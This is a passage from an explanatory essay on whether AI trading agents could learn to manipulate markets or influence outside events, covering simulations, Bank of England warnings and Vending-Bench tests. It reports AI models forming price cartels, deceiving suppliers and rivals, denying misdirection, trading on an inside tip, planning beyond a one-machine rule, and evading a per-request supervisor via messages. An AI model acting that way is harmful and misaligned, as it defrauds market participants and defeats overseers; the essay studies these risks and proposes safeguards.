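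If the agent did manipulate the price, it used information-based manipulation, as people do when they campaign to talk shares up or down. The companies existed in the simulation only as streams of orders, so a false post about Intel could not frighten its lenders or drive away its customers. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a trading agent would learn to damage a business.

### Later simulations with messages

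In *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams*, Byrd (2025) published the code for minABIDES, a simulator of the same kind that is less than a thousand lines long. Other researchers could use it to repeat the experiment, though none appears to have published a replication. Byrd presented another paper on the subject, *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (Byrd, 2025), at a conference in November 2025.

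More recent simulations have richer social settings, but researchers generally tell the manipulators what to do. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) put ten language-model agents in a simulated crypto exchange where they could trade, send messages and create new tokens. The researchers told a wealthy agent to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan its exit. The agents worked out the wording and timing themselves. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this does not test whether a model would invent the scheme unprompted.

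The experiment shows why an agent that both trades and posts is hard to supervise. In half of the runs, a separate program reviewed each financial request and could block it, but had no power over messages. In one run, it repeatedly blocked attempts to cash out after the token had been promoted. It let a later request through, and the agents' records show a change in token holdings at about the same time. A supervisor that judges one request at a time can miss a scheme in which most of the deception happens in messages.

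In *WolfSociety* (2026), ordinary traders have limited attention and trust some senders more than others, which makes them a more realistic audience than Byrd's reader. The harmful agents are also assigned their schemes.

Real AI traders may not be much harder to fool than the reader in Byrd's experiment. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) studies an outsider who publishes one fabricated post that many similar AI traders read. They all trade in the same direction, and because each places genuine orders, the activity is hard to identify as manipulation. The study's backtest does not model how these orders would change the price, so the size of any crash can only be inferred. But if many firms used similar models to read the news, a trading agent with a social media account would reach many more readers than the one in Byrd's simulation.

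### Learning to manipulate through orders alone

A learning agent can also discover market manipulation without posting on social media. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) let an agent buy, sell, and place or cancel orders. It learned to spoof, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to create a false appearance of demand. The agent bought shares and then placed bids just below the market price. Ten fast simulated traders treated these bids as a sign of demand and pushed the price up, after which the agent could sell its shares and cancel the bids.

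This is a somewhat stronger example of discovery than the posting experiment, because the agent had to combine several ordinary trading actions in the right order. The discovery still depended on the designer, who had included traders that reacted to the order book and checked beforehand that spoofing them would be profitable.

Byrd also discouraged spoofing by training a detector to recognise it and reducing the agent's reward according to the detector's confidence. A $100 profit from a sequence rated 90% likely to be spoofing would count as $10. The agent then avoided spoofing and still made money, though less than before. The same method might work for slanted posts if somebody could build a reliable detector for them.

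*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studied an agent that had to start and finish with no shares, so it could profit on average only by moving the price. In the paper's model, a trade twice as large has much less than twice the lasting effect on the price. A trader can therefore raise the price with many small purchases, then sell in fewer, larger blocks that push it down less, which partly avoids the unraveling problem.

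The agent found profitable strategies of this kind without being given the formula for prices, as long as other factors did not move the price too much. When random movements were large, the agent could not distinguish them from the changes it had caused, and neither it nor a conventional method that started with the correct formula found a way to profit.

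## The Bank of England's warning about profit from instability

A trading program that profits by moving prices may do best in a crisis, when other traders have to sell at any price. Jonathan Hall warned in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech at the University of Exeter, that such a program might learn this and make the crisis worse. Hall is a former trader and an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that watches for threats to the UK financial system. The committee published a version of his warning in 2025. Since then the Bank has mostly focused instead on the danger that many AI agents will react to the same news in the same way.

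### Hall's argument about "Flo"

Hall imagined two trading programs built on neural networks. "Val" estimates what an asset is worth, buys it when the price is lower and sells it when the price is higher. "Flo" predicts what other traders are about to do. If Flo predicts heavy selling, it will sell an asset that is already cheap, which pushes the price further from what the asset is worth.

Some fast trading programs already work a little like Flo, studying the order book or placing small orders to see how other traders respond. Hall saw no reason why a neural network could not one day do the same over longer periods, after training in a market full of other learning programs.

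His argument then has three steps:

1. A sudden shift in supply and demand hurts Val, but Flo can learn to profit from it.
2. If Flo profits from such shifts, it has a reason to make them likelier or larger.
3. Flo may find that unstable markets offer the largest profits of all, which gives it an incentive to amplify any shock that arrives from outside.

Hall added that this incentive might stay hidden on a normal day and appear only when a shock hit. Suppose, for example, that Flo may sell short at most 100,000 shares, and that every 100,000 shares sold lower the price by $1, while buying them back raises it by the same amount. Several funds have rules that force them to sell a total of 600,000 shares if the price falls to $95.

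On a normal day the price is $100. If Flo sells 100,000 shares, the price drops to $99, and when Flo buys them back, the price returns to $100. Flo has sold and bought at the same average price of $99.50, so it has gained nothing and paid trading fees.

Then bad news takes the price to $96. Flo sells its 100,000 shares at an average of $95.50, which pushes the price to $95 and forces the funds to sell. Because the funds are selling, Flo can buy back 100,000 shares without facing the unraveling problem. The funds' other 500,000 shares push the price down to $90. If Flo buys evenly during the fall, it pays $92.50 on average and makes $300,000.

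The second step of the argument is the weakest, because Flo has to be large enough to tip the market and has to discover that doing so is profitable. Crises are rare, so a program that learned only from real trading would have few examples to learn from. Also, if the shares are really worth $96, traders like Val will want to buy at $92, and enough of them would stop the fall before Flo made much money.

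Hall said that he was speaking for himself and that his analysis was an extended thought experiment about possible future systems, not a description of anything he saw in the market. The nearest thing to evidence in the speech is a simulation by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in which AI traders learned to keep their profits high by not competing hard with one another, without being told to collude. The simulation supports his general point that programs trained for profit can learn harmful behaviour nobody asked for, but it doesn't show that they would learn to amplify a crash.

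### The committee's statement in 2025

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make such events more likely. They might do this by finding weaknesses in other firms' trading strategies, as Flo does with the funds' selling rules. The committee also warned that models could collude or manipulate markets without their human managers intending or knowing it.

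The warning carries more authority than one member's speech because it was the considered view of a public body, but the committee offered no new evidence for it. The committee described a scenario in which firms gave advanced trading models more autonomy, and said such models did not yet appear to be in widespread use at the time.

### Many agents reacting alike

The committee discussed correlated trading separately from models that seek out stress. The two dangers are easy to confuse because both make a fall in prices worse. Suppose Flo does not exist and the bad news takes the price straight to $95. The funds sell their 600,000 shares and the price drops to $89. None of the funds wanted the fall, and all of them get a poor price, but they caused it by following the same rule.

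AI could make this more common if many firms bought the same model, used the same data or arrived at similar designs. Unlike these funds, Flo profits from the fall and sells to cause it. Like Byrd's posting agent, it could do this without intending harm, simply because it had learned that doing so was profitable.

Learning by trial and error can also amplify a crisis without anybody profiting from it. In a European Central Bank working paper, Kazinnik (2026) studies AI investors that decide whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. Investors that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, which made the fund more fragile. Investors based on language models differed more in their beliefs, so they coordinated less well and were harder to predict. The kind of AI that firms choose may therefore affect how strongly AI traders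 move together.

The Bank's more recent work mainly concerns agents that react alike. In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a central banking conference in June, Breeden (2026) warned that agents responding similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility. She thought this was more likely if the agents' objectives drifted from their original goals or from public policy.

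Flo can cause a crash while pursuing the goal its owner gave it, which is profit. This differs from drift, in which an agent's goal changes, so a firm that checked only for drift would find nothing wrong.

In November 2026 the FPC again examined how markets might behave when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Hall still had broader concerns that month, warning about collusion, volatility and threats to liquidity (the ease with which people can trade without moving the price).

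Firms do not yet seem to rely on agents like Flo. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she thought this could change quickly. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, published a survey in October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered it in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The survey covers financial services generally, so it is weak evidence about trading desks.

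### From trading to events outside markets

Flo affects the world only by placing orders. Its behavior is closest to trade-based manipulation, and Hall's argument does not depend on Flo bribing an official or damaging a factory.

Trading alone can still affect events outside the market where it takes place. Polymarket traders changed the outcome of a bet by making trades that pushed Bitcoin's price in the last seconds before the bet settled. A crash can also harm people who own no shares. The FPC notes that market instability can make it harder and more expensive for businesses to borrow. If businesses closed as a result, however, the closures would be a side effect of Flo's trading. Flo would have an incentive to cause them only if it also held a position that paid out when those businesses failed.

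To interfere directly with an outside event, Flo would also need a position that depended on the event, actions besides placing orders (such as sending messages or making payments), and a way to learn that using them was profitable. Byrd supplied all three when he gave his simulated trader a social media account and an audience.

Amplifying a shock also differs from starting one. In the example, Flo only has to be trading when the bad news arrives, but it would need power over the company to produce the news itself. Hall's second step applies to both cases, since a trader that gains from a disturbance has a reason to cause it, but he describes Flo acting only through trading.

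### Would the proposed remedies work?

Human traders can have the same incentive as Flo, and the FCA deals with it through rules against market abuse. Hall suggested training agents to respect those rules. He drew on a method from the AI company Anthropic, in which a language model criticises its own answers using written principles and then learns from the criticism. Regulators could require firms to include the rule book in training, though Hall wasn't sure they needed to, because managers are already responsible for what their algorithms do.

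This should work best for traders built on language models. A program that only turns prices into orders can't read a rule book, so its designers would have to convert the rules into rewards and penalties. Byrd did this for spoofing by adding a detector that reduced his agent's reward. A detector for Flo would be harder to build, because its short sale looks the same as one by a trader who has read the bad news and expects worse. Hall also wanted firms to test whether an agent valued obeying the rules or merely avoided being caught.

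Hall also recommended stop-loss limits, which close a position once it has lost a set amount. These protect a firm from Flo's mistakes, but Flo makes money throughout the crash in the example, so its own limit never takes effect. The other funds' limits force them to sell, and Hall acknowledged that similar stop-loss rules can set off waves of selling.

A cap on the size of Flo's position would do more. With a cap of 50,000 shares, Flo could push the price only from $96 to $95.50, and the funds would not have to sell. With a cap of 500,000, it could push the price from $100 to $95 without any bad news. It would sell at $97.50 on average, buy back at about $94.50 and make $1.5 million. A large agent may therefore be able to start a crisis, not just worsen one as a small agent could.

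Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A pause gives buyers time to arrive, whether the fall comes from a trader like Flo or from funds that all follow the same rule. But it also blocks people who urgently need to sell, and traders who see a pause coming may rush to sell before it starts.

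She also asked whether an agent's goal could include public policy objectives. Suppose Flo's designers charge it $50,000 for every dollar by which its own sale lowers the price. If the sale lowers the price by $1, Flo pays $50,000 and still makes $250,000. If they charge it for the whole fall from $96 to $90, the penalty is $300,000 and wipes out the profit. However, to charge Flo only for falls it has caused, the designers would have to estimate how the price would have moved without it. A firm also has little reason to adopt such a penalty if its competitors don't, since it would give up profits that they could still earn.

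All of these remedies depend on finding out how an agent behaves in a crisis before it causes one. A replay backtest can't reveal this. Hall recommended testing agents in simulated markets with other agents, and searching for conditions that bring out harmful behaviour. In the example, a test that kept the price near $100 would have found nothing wrong with Flo. The testers would have to include a shock and funds close to their selling limits. They would also have to switch off Flo's learning during the test, or it might learn the strategy they were looking for from the simulation itself.

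A good test result would not be conclusive. Hall wanted firms to keep testing, because an agent can forget earlier training or change its behaviour in response to other agents. Breeden mentioned evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

### Project Logos

The Bank is helping to build a simulation of this general kind with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an international institution that serves central banks. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) puts language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers plan to study how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, what makes their decisions more or less alike, and how the agents amplify stress. BIS also lists "interventions in shaping behavior" among the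 project's aims.

BIS launched the project in June 2026 and does not appear to have published results yet. Its comparison of language models with rule-based managers should help show whether AI investors herd more than conventional ones. BIS has not announced some details that determine whether the project can test Hall's argument, such as whether the agents' trades will move prices and whether the agents will learn from their profits. A direct test would put the same agent through the same shock twice, once with funds that have to sell at $95 and once without them. An agent that sold more heavily just above $95 when the funds were present, and profited from their selling, would be behaving like Flo.

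## When an AI trader would find and use such routes

A trading agent that can only place orders could rarely influence a court case, a factory or a weather reading. Whether an agent could influence such things, and profit from doing so, depends first on what its actions can affect.

### Paths from an action to a reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check whether an agent can gain by influencing something. The method represents the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow from one item to another means the first directly affects the second. The items are the agent's decision, its reward, and facts about the world, such as a price or a court ruling.

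Under a theorem about causal diagrams, an agent can have a reason to control an event only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision to the event and on to its reward. This means the agent's decision must be able to change the event, and the event must be able to change the reward.

Suppose a program holds contracts that pay if a factory closes, and can only send orders. Its diagram has two separate paths:

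- order → number of contracts → profit
- factory closes → payout per contract → profit

No arrow leads from the order to the factory. The program would gain if somebody gave it control of the factory, which Everitt and colleagues call value of control, but it cannot take that control itself. If the program can also send emails, a new path appears:

- email → manager's decision → factory closes → payout per contract → profit

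Posts and payments would add more paths. For example, a post could lead customers to stop buying, or a payment could persuade a supplier to stop delivering. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive when it can use such a path to earn reward.

A path in the diagram shows where an agent might have a reason to act, but we still need the break-even condition to tell whether the reason is strong enough. Suppose the program holds 1,000 contracts that each pay $1, an email would raise the chance of closure from 20% to 25%, and sending it costs $80. The email would add only $50 to the expected payout, so the program does better by not sending it. The program still has an instrumental control incentive under the paper's definition, because it would gain from the email's effect on the factory if sending it were free. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their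 method cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

Limiting a program to orders does not remove every path either, as the last-second trading around Polymarket's Bitcoin contract showed.

To draw the diagram, a designer also has to know what affects what. This is fairly easy for a program that can only buy and sell. But if the program can write to anyone, every person who might act on a message is a possible path, and nobody could list them all.

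Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the reward so that the unwanted route no longer increases it. Their example is a program that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, which it might increase by making users more emotional and so more predictable. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from each user's original tastes, so that changing the user would not increase its reward.

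A trading firm could try the same thing. Suppose a separate model estimates that a contract has a 25% chance of paying $1, and the agent buys it at 20 cents. The firm immediately credits the agent with five cents, whatever happens later, so closing the factory would not increase the agent's reward. But the agent would also gain nothing by noticing errors in the model's estimates, which is what a firm hires a trader to do. The agent might also learn to influence the estimate if the model's inputs include anything the agent can write.

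### What an agent can find by trial and error

A program that learns only from its rewards discovers a route if using it changes those rewards during training. In a backtest that replays historical data, no action can change an outside event, because the result is already recorded.

*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) is a backtest of this kind, built from four sets of Kalshi contracts, including one on New York's highest temperature on a January day. Agents could look up prices and their own holdings, and place or cancel orders. The simulator then paid them according to the recorded result. A small language model, instructed to maximise profit, started each of the four tests with $1,000 and lost $110.62 in total. Because the results were already recorded, the model could not have learned from any amount of trading in this simulator that people can change an outcome, for example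 by warming a thermometer.

In live markets and simulations that react to the agent, trial and error works, but only for some routes. Suppose an agent's profit varies by about $200 from one action to the next, and publishing a post adds $20 on average. The agent needs roughly 800 actions with a post and 800 without to distinguish that gain from chance. If it acts every 30 seconds, this takes a little over 13 hours, or about two trading days.

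If the agent instead files a petition that takes six months to decide, 1,600 attempts made one after another would take 800 years. A simulation could speed this up, but only if its designer had built a tribunal that responded to petitions, much as Byrd built a reader that responded to posts. An agent that learns by trial and error is therefore more likely to find routes that it can use often and that pay quickly. These include slanted posts but mostly exclude bribery, lobbying and sabotage.

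### Why the training method matters

A learner may never learn to influence outside events, even when doing so would be profitable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive present if a behaviour would raise the learner's reward, and revealed if the learner would come to favour that behaviour, given enough ability and practice. Whether an incentive is revealed depends partly on how the designers train the learner.

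They tested this with a simple game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately but lowers the next turn's reward by a full point. Cooperating is like a trader paying for publicity today that raises the value of its shares tomorrow. The researchers set the learner to count only its immediate reward, so it should have defected every time, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

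The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, cooperation often became common. A copy that had cooperated just before they measured its reward got a higher score, so it was less likely to be replaced. The reward had not changed, and each copy was still learning only from its immediate reward.

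A trading firm could select for programs that use such routes without intending to. Suppose it runs 20 versions of a program, trains each one on its profit over the next minute, and keeps the versions that earned the most over a month. A version whose posts happen to attract buyers a week later will tend to survive, even though its training rewarded only profit over the next minute, and the firm may never learn why that version did so well.

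Influence also appeared without any selection among copies. Krueger and colleagues trained five learners with Q-learning, again counting only the immediate reward, and three of them cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. When such a learner switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 once and then loses 0.5 on each further turn, so its estimate of the value of defecting soon drops and it goes back to cooperating. Five runs are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that counting only the immediate reward doesn't guarantee that a learner will ignore the future.

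In a more realistic test, a simulated news service tried to predict which articles its users would click. Its choices affected what users liked and who kept using the service. With population-based training, its predictions improved faster, but its users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among learners that were right more than 60% of the time, those trained this way changed their users more than equally accurate learners trained normally, while below 60% they changed their users less. A firm that finds no sign of influence when it tests a weak trading program therefore shouldn't assume that a better one will behave the same way.

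Krueger and colleagues also tried to remedy this by moving each learner to a different copy of the game after every turn, so that another learner received the benefit of its cooperation. Cooperation fell to nearly the normal level in most cases, but the method did not work well for the news service.

A firm could similarly move its programs between trading accounts every day, so that if one spent money on influence, the profit would go to the program that took over its account. However, the method assumes that what happens in one copy doesn't affect the others. In a real market, a program that had talked up a share would still gain if its next account held the same share.

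### What a language model has already read

A language model may not need to experiment to find such routes, because its training text probably includes news reports about the Dortmund bomber, Ackman's lobbying and rigged baseball pitches, along with court decisions and finance textbooks. A model told that it holds a large bet on one official's decision can work out from these examples that the official is worth contacting. The language model in Byrd's experiment accused other traders of trying to "pump and dump", so it had evidently learned about such schemes before it wrote any posts.

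A language model can learn from text about slow and rare routes that trial and error misses, such as a petition that took years. This knowledge also makes a replay backtest less reassuring, because the model may have learned that influence is possible and simply have no opportunity to use it in the test. A program trained only on recorded prices probably has not learned that influence is possible.

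The same reading could discourage an AI trader. The bomber went to prison, Ackman lost money and Bass stopped filing petitions. A model that draws on these cases accurately should predict that most such schemes will be expensive or fail, although its training text leaves out successful schemes that nobody discovered.

Language models can also adapt to a market while they trade, without further training. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put groups of six language-model agents in a simulated market for 50 periods. Each agent forecast the price of an asset that was worth 60, and higher forecasts pushed the price up. Some advanced models that normally forecast a price close to 60 began to follow trends when other agents were doing so. They could earn more this way than less sophisticated agents did, but they also contributed to larger price swings.

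The agents were adapting to one another, which is different from deliberately moving the price. The price depended on the average forecast, so an agent acting alone had to raise its forecast by 31.5 to raise the price by 5. An agent was paid nothing if its forecast missed by more than 7, so exaggerating that much would normally have earned it nothing that period. The agents still adjusted to the market within 50 periods, though nobody had given them its exact formula.

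### Tests of profit-seeking agents

An agent that has the means and knows about them may still not use them. In 2023 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested whether a language model trading shares in a simulation would break a rule under pressure. As Schneier (2023) describes in *AI Decides to Engage in Insider Trading*, the model's manager told it that the company needed better results, the model failed to find safer trades, and an employee predicted a market downturn. Another employee then gave the model an inside tip, and it traded on the tip even though the employee had made clear that management would not approve.

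That model is now several generations old, and the test, like the case of the soldier who allegedly bet on Maduro's capture, concerned secret information rather than influence over events. The model also didn't have to discover anything, because the tip arrived in a message.

Newer tests give agents more freedom. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI agent evaluation company Andon Labs, a language model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, sets prices and answers customers. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location, and each tries to earn more than the others. Each model has something like a short position in its rivals, because it can win by making them do worse.

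In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel in the Arena. It also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later, according to Futurism.

A few months later, Andon Labs ran the Arena with Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14, the business magazine Inc. Russia reports. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to intervene, fine Opus 5 or disqualify it. Like Ackman, Sol appealed to an authority that could hurt a company it wanted to do badly, though Sol was complaining about a price cut it had made first.

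Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six Arena runs and broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. When negotiating, it invented cheaper offers from other suppliers. It recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against it, but still moved towards similar arrangements later, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

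Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 also went beyond the business it had been given. It started selling goods wholesale, offered rivals discounts if they charged the retail prices it preferred, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also planned to install a second machine, although the test allowed only one. The wholesale business is better evidence of discovery than Byrd's experiment, because nobody had built that option into the test.

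The latest results are mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the models did not collude, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol earned the most on its own, averaging $14,428 over six runs, against $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Opus 5.5.

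These figures don't show whether dishonesty raises profits. To find out, Andon Labs would have to compare each model with the same model instructed to deal honestly. The refund results suggest that dishonesty sometimes doesn't help. Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 over its six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won.

The simulation also left out most of what deters people. Management answered every complaint with the same automatic reply and never stepped in. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests carried no clear penalty. In the break-even condition, both the chance of punishment and the penalty were close to zero.

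Inc. Russia also reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the researchers regarded the findings as individual observations, not a firm basis for ranking models. Behavior in a simulation may not carry over to real life, just as a person who bluffs at poker may be honest at work. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but that nobody has shown this of current models. In 2026, AI agents also acted outside their assigned scope on real computer systems, including in a cyberattack that the AI company Hugging Face disclosed.

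Every experiment described here took place in a simulation, so none shows how often real trading agents try to influence events. The vending tests come closest to the question, because the models chose their own methods. But the models made their profits by running a business, and none held a bet on anything outside that business.

### How AI traders compare with human ones

Several terms in the break-even condition change when the trader is an AI. The trader in the first example needed 10,667 contracts to cover a $3,000 act and an expected penalty of $5,000. If a program could achieve the same effect with $300 of messages and the expected penalty stayed the same, the break-even position would fall to about 7,067 contracts.

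But a court cannot imprison a program, and a fine falls on the firm that runs it. If the program's reward counts only trading profit, the penalty does not affect its calculation, and it breaks even at 400 contracts. Between 400 and 7,067 contracts, the program gains from an act that loses its owner money on average. The owner can correct this by deducting expected penalties from the reward, but must first notice what the program is doing.

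The saving applies mainly to acts that consist of words. An AI trader can write a thousand different letters for less than a person would charge to write one, but it would still have to pay someone to do a physical task, such as standing beside a thermometer.

An AI trader can also try many more times. If each message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, and the attempts are independent, then sending 1,000 messages gives about a 63% chance of at least one success. But if each message also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching somebody who reports it, the chance of at least one report is also about 63%. Repeated attempts therefore help an AI trader most where nobody keeps track of the failed ones.

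Position size depends on the firm's limits, but many small positions can add up. Suppose 20 copies of a program each hold 1,000 of the original trader's contracts. One copy would gain $750 from an act with an expected cost of $8,000, so a copy rewarded only for its own profit has no reason to act. If the firm rewards all the copies for their combined profit, the gain is $15,000, and any one of them has a reason to act even if the firm limits each copy's position.

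Attempts to influence outside events could be easier to detect when the trader is an AI than when it is a person. A firm can record every message and order an AI sends, whereas investigators had to piece together the Dortmund bomber's plan. Language models also write out some of their reasoning, as Opus 5 did about refunds, though a program that only outputs numbers, like Byrd's trader, does not. These records help only if somebody reads them, and a firm that is making money has little reason to look closely.

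Moral reluctance also holds many people back. Developers train language models to refuse many harmful requests, and this training may have a similar effect, but the vending tests suggest that it is unreliable when the harm is modest and the goal is profit. A program trained only on its trading results has no such restraint unless its designers build one into the reward.

### Proving intent

Liability for market manipulation and securities fraud often depends on what the accused intended. If a program slants its posts because doing so earned more reward in training, it is hard to say that the program intended anything, and its owner may not have known about the slant.

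Prosecutors would have a fairly simple case against an owner who told the program to mislead investors, or who read its messages and let it continue. An owner who told it only to maximise profit and never checked what it did would be harder to convict of an offence that requires intent. A duty to supervise would make it easier to hold that owner liable, because a regulator would have to show only that the owner failed to check.

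Investigators could run a program again with one fact changed to learn whether it would have acted differently, which they can rarely establish about a person. This would be a practical version of a definition of intention by Kleiman-Weiner and others, which removes parts of a causal diagram to find out which ones an agent means to control. Everitt and colleagues consider that earlier definition promising but not fully worked out.

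Suppose a program that owns a company's shares praises the company in 95 runs out of 100. Investigators then give it the same news but a short position, and it praises the company in only 5. The position must explain most of the difference.

This would show why the program acted, but not what its owner intended. It would also require the exact version of the program and the information it had at the time, which a firm might not have kept. A language model that recognised the test might behave differently.

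### Whether forecasting is cheaper

One objection is that an AI trader can make money more easily by predicting events than by causing them. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and a good forecaster knows its true chance of paying is 25%. On 20,000 contracts, she expects to make $1,000 without breaking any law. The trader who influences the outcome expects to make $7,000 after costs and penalties. The forecaster earns more if she can find more than seven such opportunities in the time he needs to influence one outcome.

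This probably holds for most trading and helps explain why manipulation isn't everywhere, but it holds less well as forecasting improves. If many AI traders read the same news and correct the same mistakes, the forecaster's five cents may shrink to half a cent, and she would then need more than 70 opportunities. The gain from changing the outcome doesn't shrink in the same way, because other traders can't predict an act that the manipulator has kept secret.

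An agent can also both forecast and interfere. It may buy 20,000 contracts because its forecast is good, and only then be able to increase its profit with little effort by sending an email that influences the outcome. As long as forecasting and interfering don't compete for the same time or money, profitable forecasting doesn't remove the incentive to interfere.

### Limiting the tools

A second objection is that trading firms decide what their programs can do. This is a strong point, since a program that can only send orders has very few ways to influence outside events. Letting it read the news adds little risk of such influence, because reading may help it find a route but does not give it the means to use one. The risk rises when it can also write to people or pay them.

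An agent that cannot contact a regulator can still advise its manager to contact one, and the manager may agree, as Ackman would have. At least a person then knows about the plan and has to answer for it.

Firms also connect programs to one another. Suppose one agent trades, another writes the firm's public commentary, and both read the same notes. Neither agent can both trade and publish, but if the trading agent can also write in the notes, the two together have what Byrd gave his single trader. A firm would see this only if it drew one diagram of the whole system.

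Limits written into an agent's instructions are weaker than limits built into its software. Andon Labs' rules allowed Opus 5 one machine, but it planned for two. Instructions still have some effect. In research TechRepublic describes on AI systems that manage other AI systems, a clear ban on coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. TechRepublic recommends that firms explicitly forbid false statements and have a person review any decision that affects outsiders and exceeds a set level of risk or value.

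That level should depend on the agent's position. An email to a factory manager is harmless from an agent with no stake in the factory, but the same email should be checked more closely if the agent holds 20,000 contracts on the factory's closure. A reviewer who sees only the message cannot tell the two cases apart.
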